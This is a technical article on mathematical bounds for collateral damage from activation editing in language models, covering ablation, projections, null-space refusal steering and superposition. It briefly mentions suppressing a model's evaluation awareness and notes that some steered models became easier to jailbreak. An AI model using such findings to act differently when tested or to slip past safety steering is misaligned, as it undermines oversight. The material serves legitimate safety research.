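# Provable bounds on collateral damage from activation editing: what they can deliver

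## Activation edits and the meaning of collateral damage

Activation editing techniques change a language model's behavior by replacing one of its internal vectors while it runs and letting the rest of the computation continue. The trained weights stay the same. The usual edits are simple linear algebra, such as adding a fixed vector or deleting the part of a vector that points in a given direction. Most edits also have unintended effects, called collateral damage. A provable bound on collateral damage is a theorem that the unintended change cannot exceed a stated amount under stated conditions.

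Many edits aim to control behaviour. Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* describes inhibiting the model's internal representations of evaluation awareness, roughly its recognition that it is being tested. In a 2025 Alignment Forum post, Hua reports that such edits made the model voice this recognition less often. If the edits had also weakened the model's refusals, any bad behaviour that followed would be poor evidence about evaluation awareness.

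Other edits are experiments to test whether a model uses the information in its activations. An activation can contain information that the model doesn't use, so researchers overwrite the information and see how the output changes. *Beliefs in feedback* (2026) does this with transformers that represent the beliefs of interacting agents. After the researchers splice in a counterfactual belief, the model predicts the next token for the new situation almost as well as the unedited model does for the old one. This supports the claim that the represented belief affects the model's predictions only if the splice changed that belief and little else.

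Edits can also remove a protected attribute, such as gender, from a vector, sometimes so completely that no linear predictor can recover it. Setting the whole vector to zero would do this, so the difficulty is in preserving the vector's other information.

### The residual stream, feature directions and readings

A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a vector of d numbers. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe what happens next in terms of a residual stream, a running vector for each token to which every layer adds its output. A layer has two components. Attention brings in information from earlier tokens, and a feed-forward network, or MLP, processes each token's vector on its own:

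- h_mid = h + Attention(Norm(h), with the normalised vectors of earlier tokens)
- h_next = h_mid + MLP(Norm(h_mid))

Norm is a rescaling step. After the last layer, a matrix converts the vector into one score per vocabulary item, called a logit, and softmax converts the logits into probabilities for the next token. An activation h is the value of the stream at one token and one layer. Its dimension d ranges from hundreds in small models to tens of thousands in large ones.

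Elhage and colleagues point out that information added to the residual stream persists unless a later layer deletes it. An edit halfway up the model therefore reaches every later layer without being reapplied, and so do its side effects. Elhage and colleagues also saw hints that some neurons and attention heads delete information by reading what other layers have written and writing out its negative.

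Editing a property requires first finding it in h. The common assumption is that a property corresponds to a direction, a unit vector f, and that its strength is the inner product of f with h, called the reading of f. The inner product of two vectors is the sum of their entry-by-entry products, so for h = (3, 4, 12) and f = (0.6, 0.8, 0), the reading is 1.8 + 3.2 + 0 = 5. The inner product of two unit feature directions is called their overlap, and it is zero when they are perpendicular.

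Researchers often estimate f by subtracting one average from another. In *Angular Steering*, Vu and Nguyen (2025) ran 416 harmful and 512 harmless instructions through a model, averaged each group's activations at the final token, and used the difference as a candidate direction for refusal. Other researchers use the weights of a trained classifier, or a sparse autoencoder, which learns a large dictionary of directions and describes each activation with a few of them. Some properties may not lie along a single line. The survey *Taxonomy, Opportunities, and Challenges of Representation Engineering for Large Language Models* (2025) lists proposals that features form clusters, circles or curved surfaces. If so, a guarantee about readings misses part of the property it is supposed to protect.

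### The edits as formulas

In the table, ⟨f, h⟩ is the inner product of f and h. Each edit acts on the same activation, h = (3, 4, 12), which has length 13, with f = (1, 0, 0). The columns of the matrix B are orthonormal, meaning they have length 1 and are at right angles to each other. R rotates vectors within a plane, and P projects onto that plane. In the last two rows, the first two axes span the plane or subspace.

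| Edit | Formula | Result | Length of the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Addition (α = 2, v = f) | h' = h + αv | (5, 4, 12) | 2 |
| Ablation | h' = h − ⟨f, h⟩f | (0, 4, 12) | 3 |
| Scaling (c = ½) | h' = h + (c − 1)⟨f, h⟩f | (1.5, 4, 12) | 1.5 |
| Setting the reading (s = 1) | h' = h + (s − ⟨f, h⟩)f | (1, 4, 12) | 2 |
| Rotation (90°) | h' = h − Ph + RPh | (−4, 3, 12) | 7.1 |
| Subspace projection (α = 1) | h' = h − αBBᵀh | (0, 0, 12) | 5 |

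Addition makes the same change to every activation. In every other row, the change depends on h, so bounding its size requires knowing something about the activations that will occur. Even for addition, the change is uniform only at the edited layer. *Activation-Conditioned Self-Distillation* (2026) notes that a fixed vector's effect on the output depends on the hidden state and on the computation that follows.

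Some variants edit only when needed. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) moves an activation only if its reading ρ falls on the wrong side of a boundary m. One of its methods sets the reading to a target value. Another reflects it across the boundary, changing ρ to 2m − ρ, so the activations furthest from the boundary move the most.

Rotation is appealing because it preserves length. The rotated vector still has length 13, but it has moved further than under any other edit in the table, and its second coordinate has changed from 4 to 3. Vu and Nguyen argue that confining the rotation to a plane limits interference. This is right for features perpendicular to the plane, but the rotation can still change features that are perpendicular only to f.

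Subspace projection is ablation for several directions at once. In the formula that Sharma, Schroeder de Witt and colleagues (2026) use in *A Low-Rank Subspace Analysis of LLM Interventions*, setting α below 1 removes only a fraction of the activation's component in the subspace. If the directions form the rows of a matrix V and are not orthonormal, the projection is Vᵀ(VVᵀ)†V, where † marks a generalised inverse that also works when some directions are redundant. *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models* (2026) gives this form and treats addition as a test of whether the directions are sufficient to produce a behaviour, and ablation as a test of whether they are necessary for it. Collateral damage especially weakens the evidence from ablation, since a behaviour can also disappear because the edit broke something else.

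### Three levels of damage

Collateral damage from an activation edit can occur at three levels. The first is the edited layer, where the readings of other features may change. *Minimizing Collateral Damage in Activation Steering* (Nguyen, Nguyen et al., 2026) uses the term in this sense and measures the damage as the average squared change in non-target readings. The second is the later layers, whose activations may change in unintended ways. The third is the output, meaning either next-token probabilities or the behaviour of the finished text.

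An invented model with three dimensions shows how far apart these can be. Let the coordinates of h be the readings for formal tone, agreement and refusal, so that the three feature directions are orthogonal. After the edited layer comes a single feed-forward unit, which adds

3 × max(0, formality + agreement − 4)

to the refusal coordinate. The model then answers "yes" with a logit equal to agreement or "no" with a logit equal to refusal. Normalisation is left out.

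For a prompt with h = (1, 2, 0), the unit computes 1 + 2 − 4 = −1 and adds nothing. The logits are 2 and 0, which gives "yes" a probability of 0.881. Steering towards formality by adding 2 along the first axis gives h' = (3, 2, 0). The readings for agreement and refusal stay the same, and because the overlaps are zero, they would do so for any prompt at any strength, so the guarantee at level one is perfect. But the unit now computes 3 + 2 − 4 = 1 and adds 3 to refusal. The later activation is (3, 2, 3) instead of (3, 2, 0), which lowers the probability of "yes" to 0.269 and makes "no" the more likely answer.

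The standard measure of such a shift is the KL divergence. For each possible next token, it uses the logarithm of the ratio of the token's probability before the edit to its probability after, and averages these logarithms weighted by the probabilities before the edit. It is 0 when the two distributions are identical. Here it is 0.881 × ln(0.881/0.269) + 0.119 × ln(0.119/0.731), or about 0.83. Off-target KL is the same quantity restricted to tokens unrelated to the purpose of the edit. Since a change of tone should not affect a choice between yes and no, all of the 0.83 counts as off-target.

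In real models, too, Sharma and colleagues found that some pairs of behaviours with low overlap affected each other strongly, while some with high overlap barely did. Large early changes also don't always persist. *Geometric and Behavioral Stratification in Transformer Residual Streams* (2026) reports an edit, made about an eighth of the way through ten models, that rotated one component of the activation by an average of 102 degrees. By the second-to-last layer, the seven models with a conventional dense architecture had brought that component back to within 1.7 degrees of its original direction. Recovery was weaker in other architectures, and on a more varied set of prompts one of them was still off by about 30 degrees. *Interpretability without actionability* (2026) describes a single-layer edit that changed no output under any condition, and attributes this to compensation by later layers.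 That explanation is plausible, but an edit along a direction that later layers don't use would produce the same result. A figure for damage at level one is therefore neither an upper nor a lower bound on damage at level three unless a further argument connects the two.

Level three ranges from logits to conduct. In these models, each token attends only to itself and earlier tokens, so an edit cannot change the activations of earlier tokens, but it can affect all later ones, and each generated token feeds into the next. Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, edit at every token and have a second model, the judge, score the resulting text on 67 behaviours. They call a change in the steered behaviour a self-effect and a change in any other a cross-effect. Proving much about a judge's scores directly seems hard. Cai, Hu and colleagues (2026), in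 *RealControlBench*, concede that the smoothness assumptions in their theorems fit logits more naturally than such judges.

### What a bound has to state

For the invented model, it is possible to guarantee that steering towards formality by at most 1 leaves the output probabilities unchanged whenever formality and agreement sum to at most 3, because the unit never switches on. The guarantee is false if the permitted sum is raised to 3.5 or the permitted strength to 2. Cai and colleagues likewise ask that steering results for real models come with the range in which the steering was calibrated, the evaluator behind each score, the population of inputs and the size of the edit.

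Vu and Nguyen show that activations grow longer from layer to layer, so adding a vector of length 2 may be drastic at one layer and negligible at another. Cai and colleagues therefore express the strength of most of their edits as the ratio of the edit's length to the activation's. In their instruction-following tests, they selected ratios between 0.5 and 1.5, so the edit was often about as long as the activation it changed.

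A Jacobian is the matrix of first derivatives of a function with several inputs and outputs. For the function that takes (x, y) to (xy, 3x), the Jacobian at (2, 5) has rows (5, 2) and (3, 0), so raising x by 0.01 raises the two outputs by about 0.05 and 0.03. Such estimates work close to the starting point but can fail badly further away. For example, in the invented model at h = (1, 2, 0), the unit is switched off and its derivatives are all zero, so the Jacobian estimate of the harm from steering by 2 is zero.

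A Lipschitz bound holds at any distance from any starting point. It guarantees that the output changes by at most K times the change in the input, for a fixed number K. For the unit in the example, K is 3√2, or about 4.2, because a step of length 1 can raise the sum of two coordinates by at most √2, and the unit triples the result. The bound therefore allows an edit of length 2 to change refusal by up to 8.5, although the true change was 3. For a matrix, the smallest valid K is its spectral norm, the largest factor by which it stretches any vector. The matrix that sends (x, y) to (3x, y/2) has spectral norm 3. The bound is loose because it must hold at every distance, and a loose enough bound is vacuous. For example, a bound of 8.5 on the change in a probability rules out nothing, because a probability cannot change by more than 1.

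It must also be clear whether a bound covers the worst case or an average. Suppose an edit leaves 999 features untouched and shifts one reading by 10. The mean squared change over the thousand features is only 0.1, even though the changed feature might be an important one, such as refusal. Averages over inputs also involve covariance, which measures whether two quantities rise and fall together. It is the average product of their deviations from their own means. If formality reads 1, 1, 3, 3 on four prompts and agreement reads 0, 0, 2, 2, the covariance is 1. If agreement reads 0, 2, 0, 2 instead, it is 0. Two features can be orthogonal as directions and still covary across prompts. Ablating one then removes a cue to the other that later layers may have relied on.

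Whether an edit appears to cause collateral damage can depend on which inputs are tested. In *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?*, Goyal and Daumé (2026) check separately whether general abilities survive, whether closely related behaviour survives, and whether that behaviour holds up under adversarial prompts. Models they steered to refuse fewer harmless requests largely passed the first two checks but became much easier to jailbreak. A guarantee estimated on ordinary prompts would not have revealed this.

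The bounds also depend on assumptions about the model. In *Superposition Without Interference?*, Miller, Draye and Schölkopf (2026) bound the difference between the edited model's output and that of an ideal model whose features do not interfere, averaged over features and inputs. One part of the bound grows with the square of the edit's strength and with the mean squared overlap between features. The other part reflects interference that existed before the edit and remains even when the strength is zero, so the total does not measure what the edit did. The proof also assumes that a single fixed matrix maps the features to the logits. In the paper's experiments, reducing the overlaps did make edits more isolated, but the theorem does not explain this result. The edits were made after layer 13 of a 26-layer model, so the features passed through thirteen more layers of attention and feed-forward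 networks rather than a single matrix.

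## Exact guarantees at the edited layer

At the layer where an edit is made, its effect on every reading follows from linear algebra without approximation. Let u be the unit direction that the edit acts on and f the direction of some other feature. Ablation subtracts ⟨u, h⟩u from h, so the new reading of f is

⟨f, h'⟩ = ⟨f, h⟩ − ⟨u, h⟩⟨f, u⟩

The change is the removed reading times the overlap. The same substitution works for the other simple edits:

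| Edit | Change in the reading of f |
|---|---|
| Ablating u | −⟨u, h⟩⟨f, u⟩ |
| Scaling the reading of u by c | −(1 − c)⟨u, h⟩⟨f, u⟩ |
| Setting the reading of u to s | (s − ⟨u, h⟩)⟨f, u⟩ |
| Adding αv | α⟨f, v⟩ |

Suppose that u has a reading of 8, f has a reading of 2, and their overlap is 0.1. Ablating u lowers f's reading by 0.8, or 40%. Halving u's reading instead would lower f's reading by 0.4. The damage from ablation is large even though the directions are 84 degrees apart, because the relative damage is the overlap times the ratio of the two readings, which is 4 here. If u's reading were 20, ablation would reduce f's reading to zero.

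Turning the identity for ablation into a guarantee over many prompts requires a cap on the reading ⟨u, h⟩. Ablation does almost nothing when this reading is near zero, but the reading can be far from zero even on prompts that have nothing to do with the target. *Centered Ablation* (2026) explains why this can happen at the last layer, where activations cluster around one shared direction, far from the origin. If μ is the unit vector along the average activation for harmless prompts, the cosine between u and h is the sum of two parts. The first is ⟨u, μ⟩ times the cosine between h and μ, and that second cosine is close to 1 for all harmless prompts. The other part varies from prompt to prompt and averages to zero. So if activations have length 100 and ⟨u, μ⟩ is 0.08, the reading is about 8 even on unrelated prompts, and ablating u lowers f by about 0.8 on nearly all of them. Setting the reading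 to its average over harmless prompts, instead of to zero, makes the change in f average zero over those prompts, although f still shifts on individual prompts.

### Removing a whole subspace

Let P be the matrix that projects onto a subspace. Removing the subspace gives h' = h − Ph and changes the reading of f by −⟨f, Ph⟩. Only the part of f inside the subspace contributes to this inner product, so the change equals −⟨Pf, Ph⟩. An inner product is never larger than the product of the two lengths, which gives

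|change in the reading of f| ≤ ‖Pf‖ ‖Ph‖

If f is perpendicular to the subspace, Pf is zero and f keeps its reading exactly, whatever the activation.

Removing the first two axes from the earlier example, h = (3, 4, 12), gives ‖Ph‖ = 5. For f = (0.6, 0, 0.8), ‖Pf‖ is 0.6, so the bound ‖Pf‖‖Ph‖ is 3, while the actual change is −1.8. For f = (0.36, 0.48, 0.8), ‖Pf‖ is also 0.6, but Pf points the same way as Ph and the change is −3. The bound is therefore as tight as it can be without more information about f. Enlarging the subspace can only raise ‖Pf‖ and ‖Ph‖, so a more thorough removal has a weaker guarantee.

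The same argument covers any edit that moves h only within the subspace, with the length of the move in place of ‖Ph‖. For the 90-degree rotation of this activation, that length is 7.1, so the bound for either f is 4.2. When Vu and Nguyen rotated the activations of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, accuracy fell on every benchmark between 160 and 280 degrees. They suggest that other features lay partly in the plane, which would mean ‖Pf‖ was well above zero for some important f. Interactions in later layers could also have caused the drop, and accuracy alone can't distinguish the two explanations.

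### Errors in the estimated direction

All of this takes u as given, but researchers have to estimate it. Let t be the true target direction and u an estimate at angle θ from it. Then u = cos θ t + sin θ e, where e is some unit vector perpendicular to t. For an activation with reading a along t and nothing along e, ablating u subtracts a cos θ u and leaves

h' = a sin²θ t − a sin θ cos θ e

At 20 degrees, the edit leaves 12% of the original target reading along t and adds 32% of it along e with the opposite sign. If a is 10, the readings along t and e go from 10 and 0 to 1.2 and −3.2. The error also affects prompts without the target. An activation with readings of 0 along t and 10 along e gets a target reading of −3.2.

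For small angles, the remainder is proportional to θ², while the spill into e is proportional to θ. At 5 degrees, 0.8% of the target remains, but 8.7% spills into e. A test of whether the target is gone can therefore give a nearly perfect result even when the side effect is sizeable. Testing with u is worse still, because the reading along u after ablation is exactly zero no matter how bad the estimate was.

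Errors of this size are realistic. For 36 datasets, *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) compares steering vectors computed from small samples with a reference vector computed from 500 pairs of examples. For most datasets, the cosine with the reference exceeded 0.9 at 100 pairs and 0.95 at 150, which means angles below about 26 and 18 degrees. At 26 degrees, ablation would leave 19% of the target and spill 39%. At 18 degrees, it would leave 10% and spill 30%. More data reduces this error slowly. *On The Variability of Concept Activation Vectors* (2025) proves that when the concept examples are fixed, the variance of a difference between averages falls in proportion to 1/N, where N is the number of random comparison examples. The typical angle then shrinks roughly as 1/√N, so halving the spill takes about four times as many comparison examples.

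Both results concern only sampling error. If the harmful prompts in a dataset are also ruder than the harmless ones, the difference between the averages will partly reflect rudeness, however many prompts there are.

### Oblique projections

Ablation uses one direction both to measure how much to remove and to choose what to remove. An edit can also measure with a unit vector w and remove along a different unit vector v:

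h' = h − (⟨w, h⟩ / ⟨w, v⟩) v

This is an oblique projection. It sets the reading of w to zero and changes the reading of f by −⟨w, h⟩⟨f, v⟩ / ⟨w, v⟩. Features perpendicular to v therefore keep their readings, even if they overlap with w.

This can protect a chosen feature completely. In the example with readings of 8 and 2, let w be u, and let v be the part of u perpendicular to f, rescaled to length 1. The edit then takes the reading of u from 8 to 0 and leaves the reading of f at exactly 2. LEACE, a method for erasing a concept from activations, also uses an oblique projection and computes the removed direction from the statistics of the data.

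However, an oblique projection can lengthen vectors, which ordinary ablation never does. Let φ be the angle between w and v, and choose axes so that w = (1, 0) and v = (cos φ, sin φ). The edit turns (x, y) into (0, y − x tan φ). It can stretch a unit vector to a length of at most √(1 + tan²φ) = 1/cos φ, and it leaves components orthogonal to the plane unchanged. The spectral norm of the projection is therefore 1/cos φ, which is 2 when φ is 60 degrees.

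For a protected feature f whose overlap with w is o, cos φ is √(1 − o²). Protecting f at an overlap of 0.1 can lengthen an activation by at most 0.5%. At an overlap of 0.9, the factor is 2.3, and the extra length must appear in the readings of unprotected features. Protecting several features requires a v that is perpendicular to all of them. No such v exists if some combination of the protected directions equals w, which is unavoidable once they span the whole space, as they can when a model stores more features than it has dimensions.

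### Building an edit that vanishes on harmless prompts

Protecting features also requires a list of them. Null-space constrained steering protects a sample of activations instead, so nobody has to name the features they contain. Sheng, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaSteer*, use it to make models refuse jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around safety training. At each edited layer, the method works as follows:

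1. Run 720 harmful prompts through the model and record the activation at the last token of each. The average over the prompts that the model refuses, minus the average over those that it answers, is the refusal vector r.
2. Record the last-token activations of about 14,000 harmless prompts, and make them the columns of a matrix H.
3. Find every direction x that is perpendicular to all of these columns. Such directions form the null space of H. They are the eigenvectors of HHᵀ with eigenvalue zero, because ⟨x, HHᵀx⟩ = ‖Hᵀx‖², and this is zero only when x has a zero inner product with each column. Let P project onto the null space.
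4. Fit a matrix M by least squares, with a penalty on its size, so that MPh is close to r for 2,000 harmful activations.
5. While the model runs, replace h with h' = h + λΔh, where Δ = MP and λ sets the strength.

Since PH = 0, ΔH = 0 as well, so the edit is exactly zero on every sampled harmless activation. This guarantee is stronger than one about readings, because if an edit changes nothing at any token, all later activations and the output also stay the same, whatever the later layers compute.

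Step 4 uses the same target r for every harmful activation, so r factors out of the least-squares solution and the edit reduces to Δh = ⟨w, h⟩r, where w is a single vector in the null space. AlphaSteer therefore adds the refusal vector r with a strength proportional to ⟨w, h⟩. The fit pushes ⟨w, h⟩ towards 1 on harmful prompts, and the constraint fixes it at 0 on the harmless sample. Any other feature f changes by λ⟨w, h⟩⟨f, r⟩.

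Suppose, in three dimensions, that the sampled harmless activations are (2, 1, 0) and (1, 3, 0) and the sampled harmful one is (1, 1, 2). The null space of the harmless sample is the third axis. Without the penalty, w is (0, 0, 0.5), which gives a reading of 1 on the harmful activation. A new harmless activation of (5, −2, 0) gets no steering because it is a combination of the two sampled ones. But a harmless activation of (3, 1, 0.5) gets a quarter of the refusal vector, and a harmful one of (4, 4, 0) gets none.

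### The cut-off on small singular values

If a linear edit leaves every sampled activation unchanged, it also leaves every linear combination of them unchanged, which means the guarantee covers the whole span of the sample. The constraint gives no guarantee for activations outside that span.

A large sample enlarges the span but can leave no room for the edit. Llama-3.1-8B has 4,096 dimensions per activation, and the activations of 14,000 varied prompts span all of them unless they happen to lie exactly within a smaller subspace. The null space of H then contains only the zero vector, so the edit does nothing to any prompt, harmful or harmless.

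Sheng and colleagues therefore treat the smallest 60% of the eigenvalues as zero. For Llama, this gives the edit about 2,458 dimensions and leaves 1,638 protected. Their proof covers only eigenvalues that are exactly zero, so it doesn't apply as it stands to the edit they tested. *SiNGER* (2025) builds an approximate null space for the weights of a vision model and measures how much of the matrix a cut-off discards. At one layer, 773 of 1,024 directions carried 99.9% of the total energy (the sum of the squared singular values), leaving 251 for the approximate null space. Choosing the cut-off by energy at least fixes the size of the average error, whereas choosing a fixed percentage of directions does not.

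The error can be calculated exactly. The edit responds only to Ph, the exposed part of an activation h. The squared lengths of the exposed parts, summed over the sample, equal the sum of the eigenvalues that were treated as zero. For any single sampled activation, the exposed part is at most as long as the largest singular value below the cut-off (the singular values of H are the square roots of the eigenvalues of HHᵀ). The average and the worst case can differ greatly. If there are 10,000 activations and the largest such singular value is 20, the root-mean-square reading along that direction is only 20/√10,000 = 0.2, but one activation could have a reading of nearly 20 if the others had almost none.

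How much steering this produces depends on w. The steering strength on a harmless activation h is at most ‖w‖ ‖Ph‖. For a harmful activation to reach full strength, ‖w‖ must be at least 1 divided by the length of that activation's exposed part. So if harmful activations have exposed parts of length 4 and harmless ones of length 1, the bound can't be lower than 25% of full steering. If the lengths are equal, the bound doesn't exclude full refusal of a harmless prompt. Sheng and colleagues found much shorter steering vectors on harmless prompts than on harmful ones in the prompts they tested, but the constraint doesn't guarantee this difference.

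### New inputs

Sheng and colleagues measure coverage on harmless prompts outside the sample. Coverage is the share of an activation's squared length that lies in the protected subspace, and on Llama it was between 0.959 and 0.993, depending on the layer. The exposed part of the activation is longer than these figures suggest, because coverage uses squared lengths. At a coverage of 0.959, the exposed part is √0.041, or 20%, as long as the activation, and at 0.993 it is still 8% as long.

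Removing all mathematics from the harmless sample lowered the average coverage of mathematical prompts from 0.97 to 0.92. Scores on two mathematics tests barely changed, except that Qwen2.5-7B fell from 95% to 91% on GSM8K, a set of school-level problems. With 100 questions per test, that drop could be chance. So the constraint can work reasonably well on a subject missing from the sample, if that subject's activations resemble those of subjects in the sample.

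When the sample was cut from 14,000 harmless prompts to 3,000, Llama's average score on four tests of usefulness fell from 67.3 to 52.9, and the results were worse still with 1,000. A sample of 1,000 activations spans at most 1,000 dimensions, which leaves at least 3,096 exactly perpendicular to all of them. If the cut-off stayed at 60%, the 2,458 dimensions open to the edit were all truly null, so the theorem held exactly for the 1,000-prompt sample even though that version did the most damage. The damage depended on how well the sample covered new prompts, which the theorem doesn't address.

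The cut-off mattered less over a wide range. Treating anywhere from 10% to 60% of the eigenvalues as zero kept Llama's average near 67, while the share of jailbreaks it refused rose from 82% to 92%. The average fell to 63.4 at 90% and to 42.1 at 99%.

The sample is also limited to the last token of each prompt, so if the edit acts on tokens the model generates, the guarantee doesn't cover them.

### Utility results

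Sheng and colleagues tested usefulness on four benchmarks: AlpacaEval, which compares answers to general instructions with reference answers; XSTest, which has 250 harmless prompts that look unsafe; and 100 questions each from GSM8K and the harder MATH500. The table gives the average of the four scores. The fixed vector is r, which is added to every activation regardless of the prompt.

| Model | Unedited | Fixed vector | AlphaSteer |
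|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 67.1 | 29.1 | 67.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 77.6 | 19.7 | 75.9 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 63.8 | 2.4 | 62.4 |

AlphaSteer also raised the average refusal rate across seven kinds of jailbreak to above 90% on each model, from less than 50% on Llama and less than 25% on the other two. In practice, this is a large improvement over the fixed vector, but it does not achieve the theorem's zero damage. The three models answered 3, 4 and 7 fewer XSTest prompts than before. Since they always chose the most probable next token, an edit of exactly zero would have left every answer unchanged.

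Zhu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Principled Steering via Null-space Projection for Jailbreak Defense in Vision-Language Models*, apply the same constraint to models that take images as well as text. Their method, NullSteer, treats "zero or near-zero" eigenvalues as the null space. They measured usefulness with XSTest and two tests of image understanding, MM-Vet and MMBench:

| Model | MM-Vet | MMBench | XSTest |
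|---|---|---|---|
| MiniGPT-4-13B | 19.4 → 21.1 | 35.9 → 36.3 | 87.6 → 87.8 |
| LLaVA-v1.5-13B | 32.6 → 31.2 | 72.9 → 73.6 | 98.0 → 98.8 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 49.1 → 49.0 | 78.0 → 78.8 | 73.6 → 74.5 |

Seven of the nine scores rose slightly, and the largest drop was 1.4 points. On MiniGPT-4, the success rate of the strongest image-based jailbreaks fell from 54% to 7%.

The null-space guarantee may not explain much of this. Zhu and colleagues found that usefulness stopped improving at about eight harmless activations, which span at most eight dimensions out of thousands, so the constraint protects very little of the space. The penalised least-squares fit is another possible explanation. Its solution is exactly zero on anything perpendicular to the 96 projected harmful activations, so the edit may have changed harmless inputs little mainly because they overlapped little with those activations.

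Other researchers' tests have been less favourable. In *PatchBench*, Canesse, Le Bail and colleagues (2026) refitted AlphaSteer on four models, using harmless prompts from two of the same datasets. For each model, they took 50 harmful prompts that it had answered and wrote ten similar but harmless prompts for each one. Five kept the original's structure, and five reused its alarming words. They also ran MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge.

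| Model | Harmless neighbours not refused (%) | MMLU accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 98.6 → 94.2 | 66.5 → 61.6 |
| Mistral-7B | 99.2 → 95.8 | 62.0 → 51.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 97.1 → 73.8 | 68.3 → 65.8 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 98.8 → 94.8 | 58.4 → 48.2 |

On Llama-4-Scout, a much larger model, the share of harmless neighbours not refused fell from 98.6% to 74.8%. *Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering* (2025), which proposes a competing method, also reports that AlphaSteer lowered MMLU accuracy, most on Qwen 2.5 7B.

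Canesse and colleagues chose their own steering strengths and didn't measure coverage, so their results don't prove that the new prompts fell outside the protected subspace. The results on Llama-3.1-8B do suggest it, because most of the prompts that model wrongly refused shared the structure of a harmful prompt rather than its words. XSTest mainly checks for overreaction to words, which may be why Sheng and colleagues saw so little damage on the same model. Adding harmless prompts with these structures to the sample would protect them, but if their activations are close to those of the harmful prompts, it would also remove the directions the edit needs to tell the two apart.

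## Superposition: more features than dimensions

An oblique projection can protect a list of features only until their directions span the whole space, and language models probably store enough features to span it. A layer with 4,096 dimensions has at most 4,096 mutually orthogonal directions, and text has far more properties than that. Superposition is the storage of more features than dimensions, using directions that overlap. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes the resulting interference, in which reading one feature also picks up part of every overlapping feature active on the same input. Because of the same overlaps, editing one feature also changes the readings of others.

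In what follows, m is the number of features, d is the number of dimensions, and f₁, …, f_m are the unit feature directions.

### No edit can leave every other reading unchanged

Suppose the non-target features span the space, and an edit Δ = h' − h leaves all of their readings unchanged, so that ⟨fᵢ, Δ⟩ = 0 for each of them. Because they span the space, Δ is itself some combination Σcᵢfᵢ of them. Then

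‖Δ‖² = ⟨Σcᵢfᵢ, Δ⟩ = Σcᵢ⟨fᵢ, Δ⟩ = 0

so the edit is zero.

A nonzero edit Δ has to change most readings. A feature's reading stays the same only if the feature is perpendicular to Δ, and the directions perpendicular to Δ form a space of d − 1 dimensions. If every set of d features is linearly independent, as random directions almost surely are, at most d − 1 features lie in that space. With 100,000 such features in 4,096 dimensions, every nonzero edit therefore changes at least 95,905 readings.

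Protecting one feature from an edit can increase the edit's effect on another, as happens with three features in a plane at 120 degrees to each other. Each pair has an overlap of −0.5, so adding f₁ to the activation changes the three readings by 1, −0.5 and −0.5. An edit perpendicular to f₂ can also raise the first reading by 1 while leaving the second unchanged, but it must be 15% longer, and it lowers the third reading by 1 instead of 0.5.

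### How small the overlaps can be

The changes might still be harmless if all the overlaps were tiny, but the Welch bound limits how small they can all be at once. Let F be the matrix whose columns are the features, and let G = FᵀF be the m × m matrix of all overlaps, which has ones on its diagonal.

1. The eigenvalues of G add up to m, the sum of its diagonal, and at most d of them are nonzero.
2. If at most d numbers add up to m, their squares add up to at least m²/d.
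3. The squares of the eigenvalues have the same sum as the squares of the entries of G, and the diagonal contributes m to that sum. The squared overlaps therefore add up to at least m²/d − m = m(m − d)/d.
4. There are m(m − 1) off-diagonal entries, so the average squared overlap is at least (m − d)/(d(m − 1)).

The largest overlap must be at least the square root of this average:

largest overlap ≥ √((m − d) / (d(m − 1)))

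For d = 4,096 and m = 100,000, this is about 0.015. Reaching it requires all the overlaps to be equal in size. Liu, Liu and Gore (2025), in *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, note that this is possible only if m is at most d(d + 1)/2, which is about 8.4 million here.

Random directions have a root-mean-square overlap of 1/√d, or 0.0156, only 2% above the minimum, but their largest overlaps are much bigger. The largest overlap between one given direction and the other 99,999 is typically about √(2 ln m / d), or 0.075. Across all five billion pairs, the largest is about √(4 ln m / d), or 0.106. A lemma in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (Garg, Kleinberg and Peng, 2026) implies that with 99% probability no pair exceeds 0.116. Overlaps of this size can matter, as the earlier ablation example with an overlap of 0.1 showed.

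### Evenly spread features

Features form a tight frame when they are spread so evenly that FFᵀ = (m/d)I, where I is the identity matrix. The total squared change in all the readings is then

Σ⟨fᵢ, Δ⟩² = ΔᵀFFᵀΔ = (m/d)‖Δ‖²

which depends on the length of the edit but not on its direction. The three features in the plane are a tight frame with m/d = 1.5. Adding f₁ gives 1 + 0.25 + 0.25 = 1.5, as it should. The edit that protects f₂ gives 1 + 0 + 1 = 2, because its squared length is 4/3.

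For a tight frame of 100,000 features in 4,096 dimensions, m/d is 24.4. If the edit runs along a feature, the target accounts for 1 part in 24.4 of the total squared change in readings, and the other 96% falls on non-target features. That 96% is spread thinly, so a typical non-target reading changes by 0.015 per unit of edit length, or 0.15 for an edit of length 10. Only a shorter edit reduces the total, and the shortest edit that changes the target reading by a given amount runs along the target direction. Plain addition therefore already does the least total damage.

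A model can isolate some features better only by isolating others worse. The diagonal of FFᵀ sums to m, so the total squared change from a unit edit, averaged over all edit directions, is m/d however the features are arranged. Shi and colleagues measure isolation by feature capacity, which for unit directions is 1 divided by the total squared change from a unit edit along the feature. Each capacity is at most 1, and they sum to at most d. If a model gave 1,000 important features a dimension each, the other 99,000 would share 3,096 dimensions, and a unit edit along one of them would cause a total squared change of about 32 instead of 24.4.

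Later layers might avoid some of this interference by reading a feature along a different direction from the one that stores it. Garg and colleagues call the reading direction the probe vector and the storing direction the representation vector. Suppose a model stores "cat" along (1, 0) and "happy" along (0.6, 0.8), which overlap by 0.6. A "cat" probe of (1, −0.75) has an inner product of 1 with the "cat" direction and 0 with the "happy" direction, so an edit along "happy" doesn't change what it reads. Large overlaps between stored directions therefore don't prove that an edit will cause damage.

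When there are more features than dimensions, changing the probes can't remove all of the interference, because the matrix of inner products between probes and stored directions has rank at most d and so can't equal the m × m identity. Shi and colleagues show that in a tight frame, the best linear probes reduce the total squared error by a factor of m/d, or 24.4 here. But those probes are the feature directions multiplied by d/m, so they shrink the interference and the signal by the same factor.

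### How small errors add up

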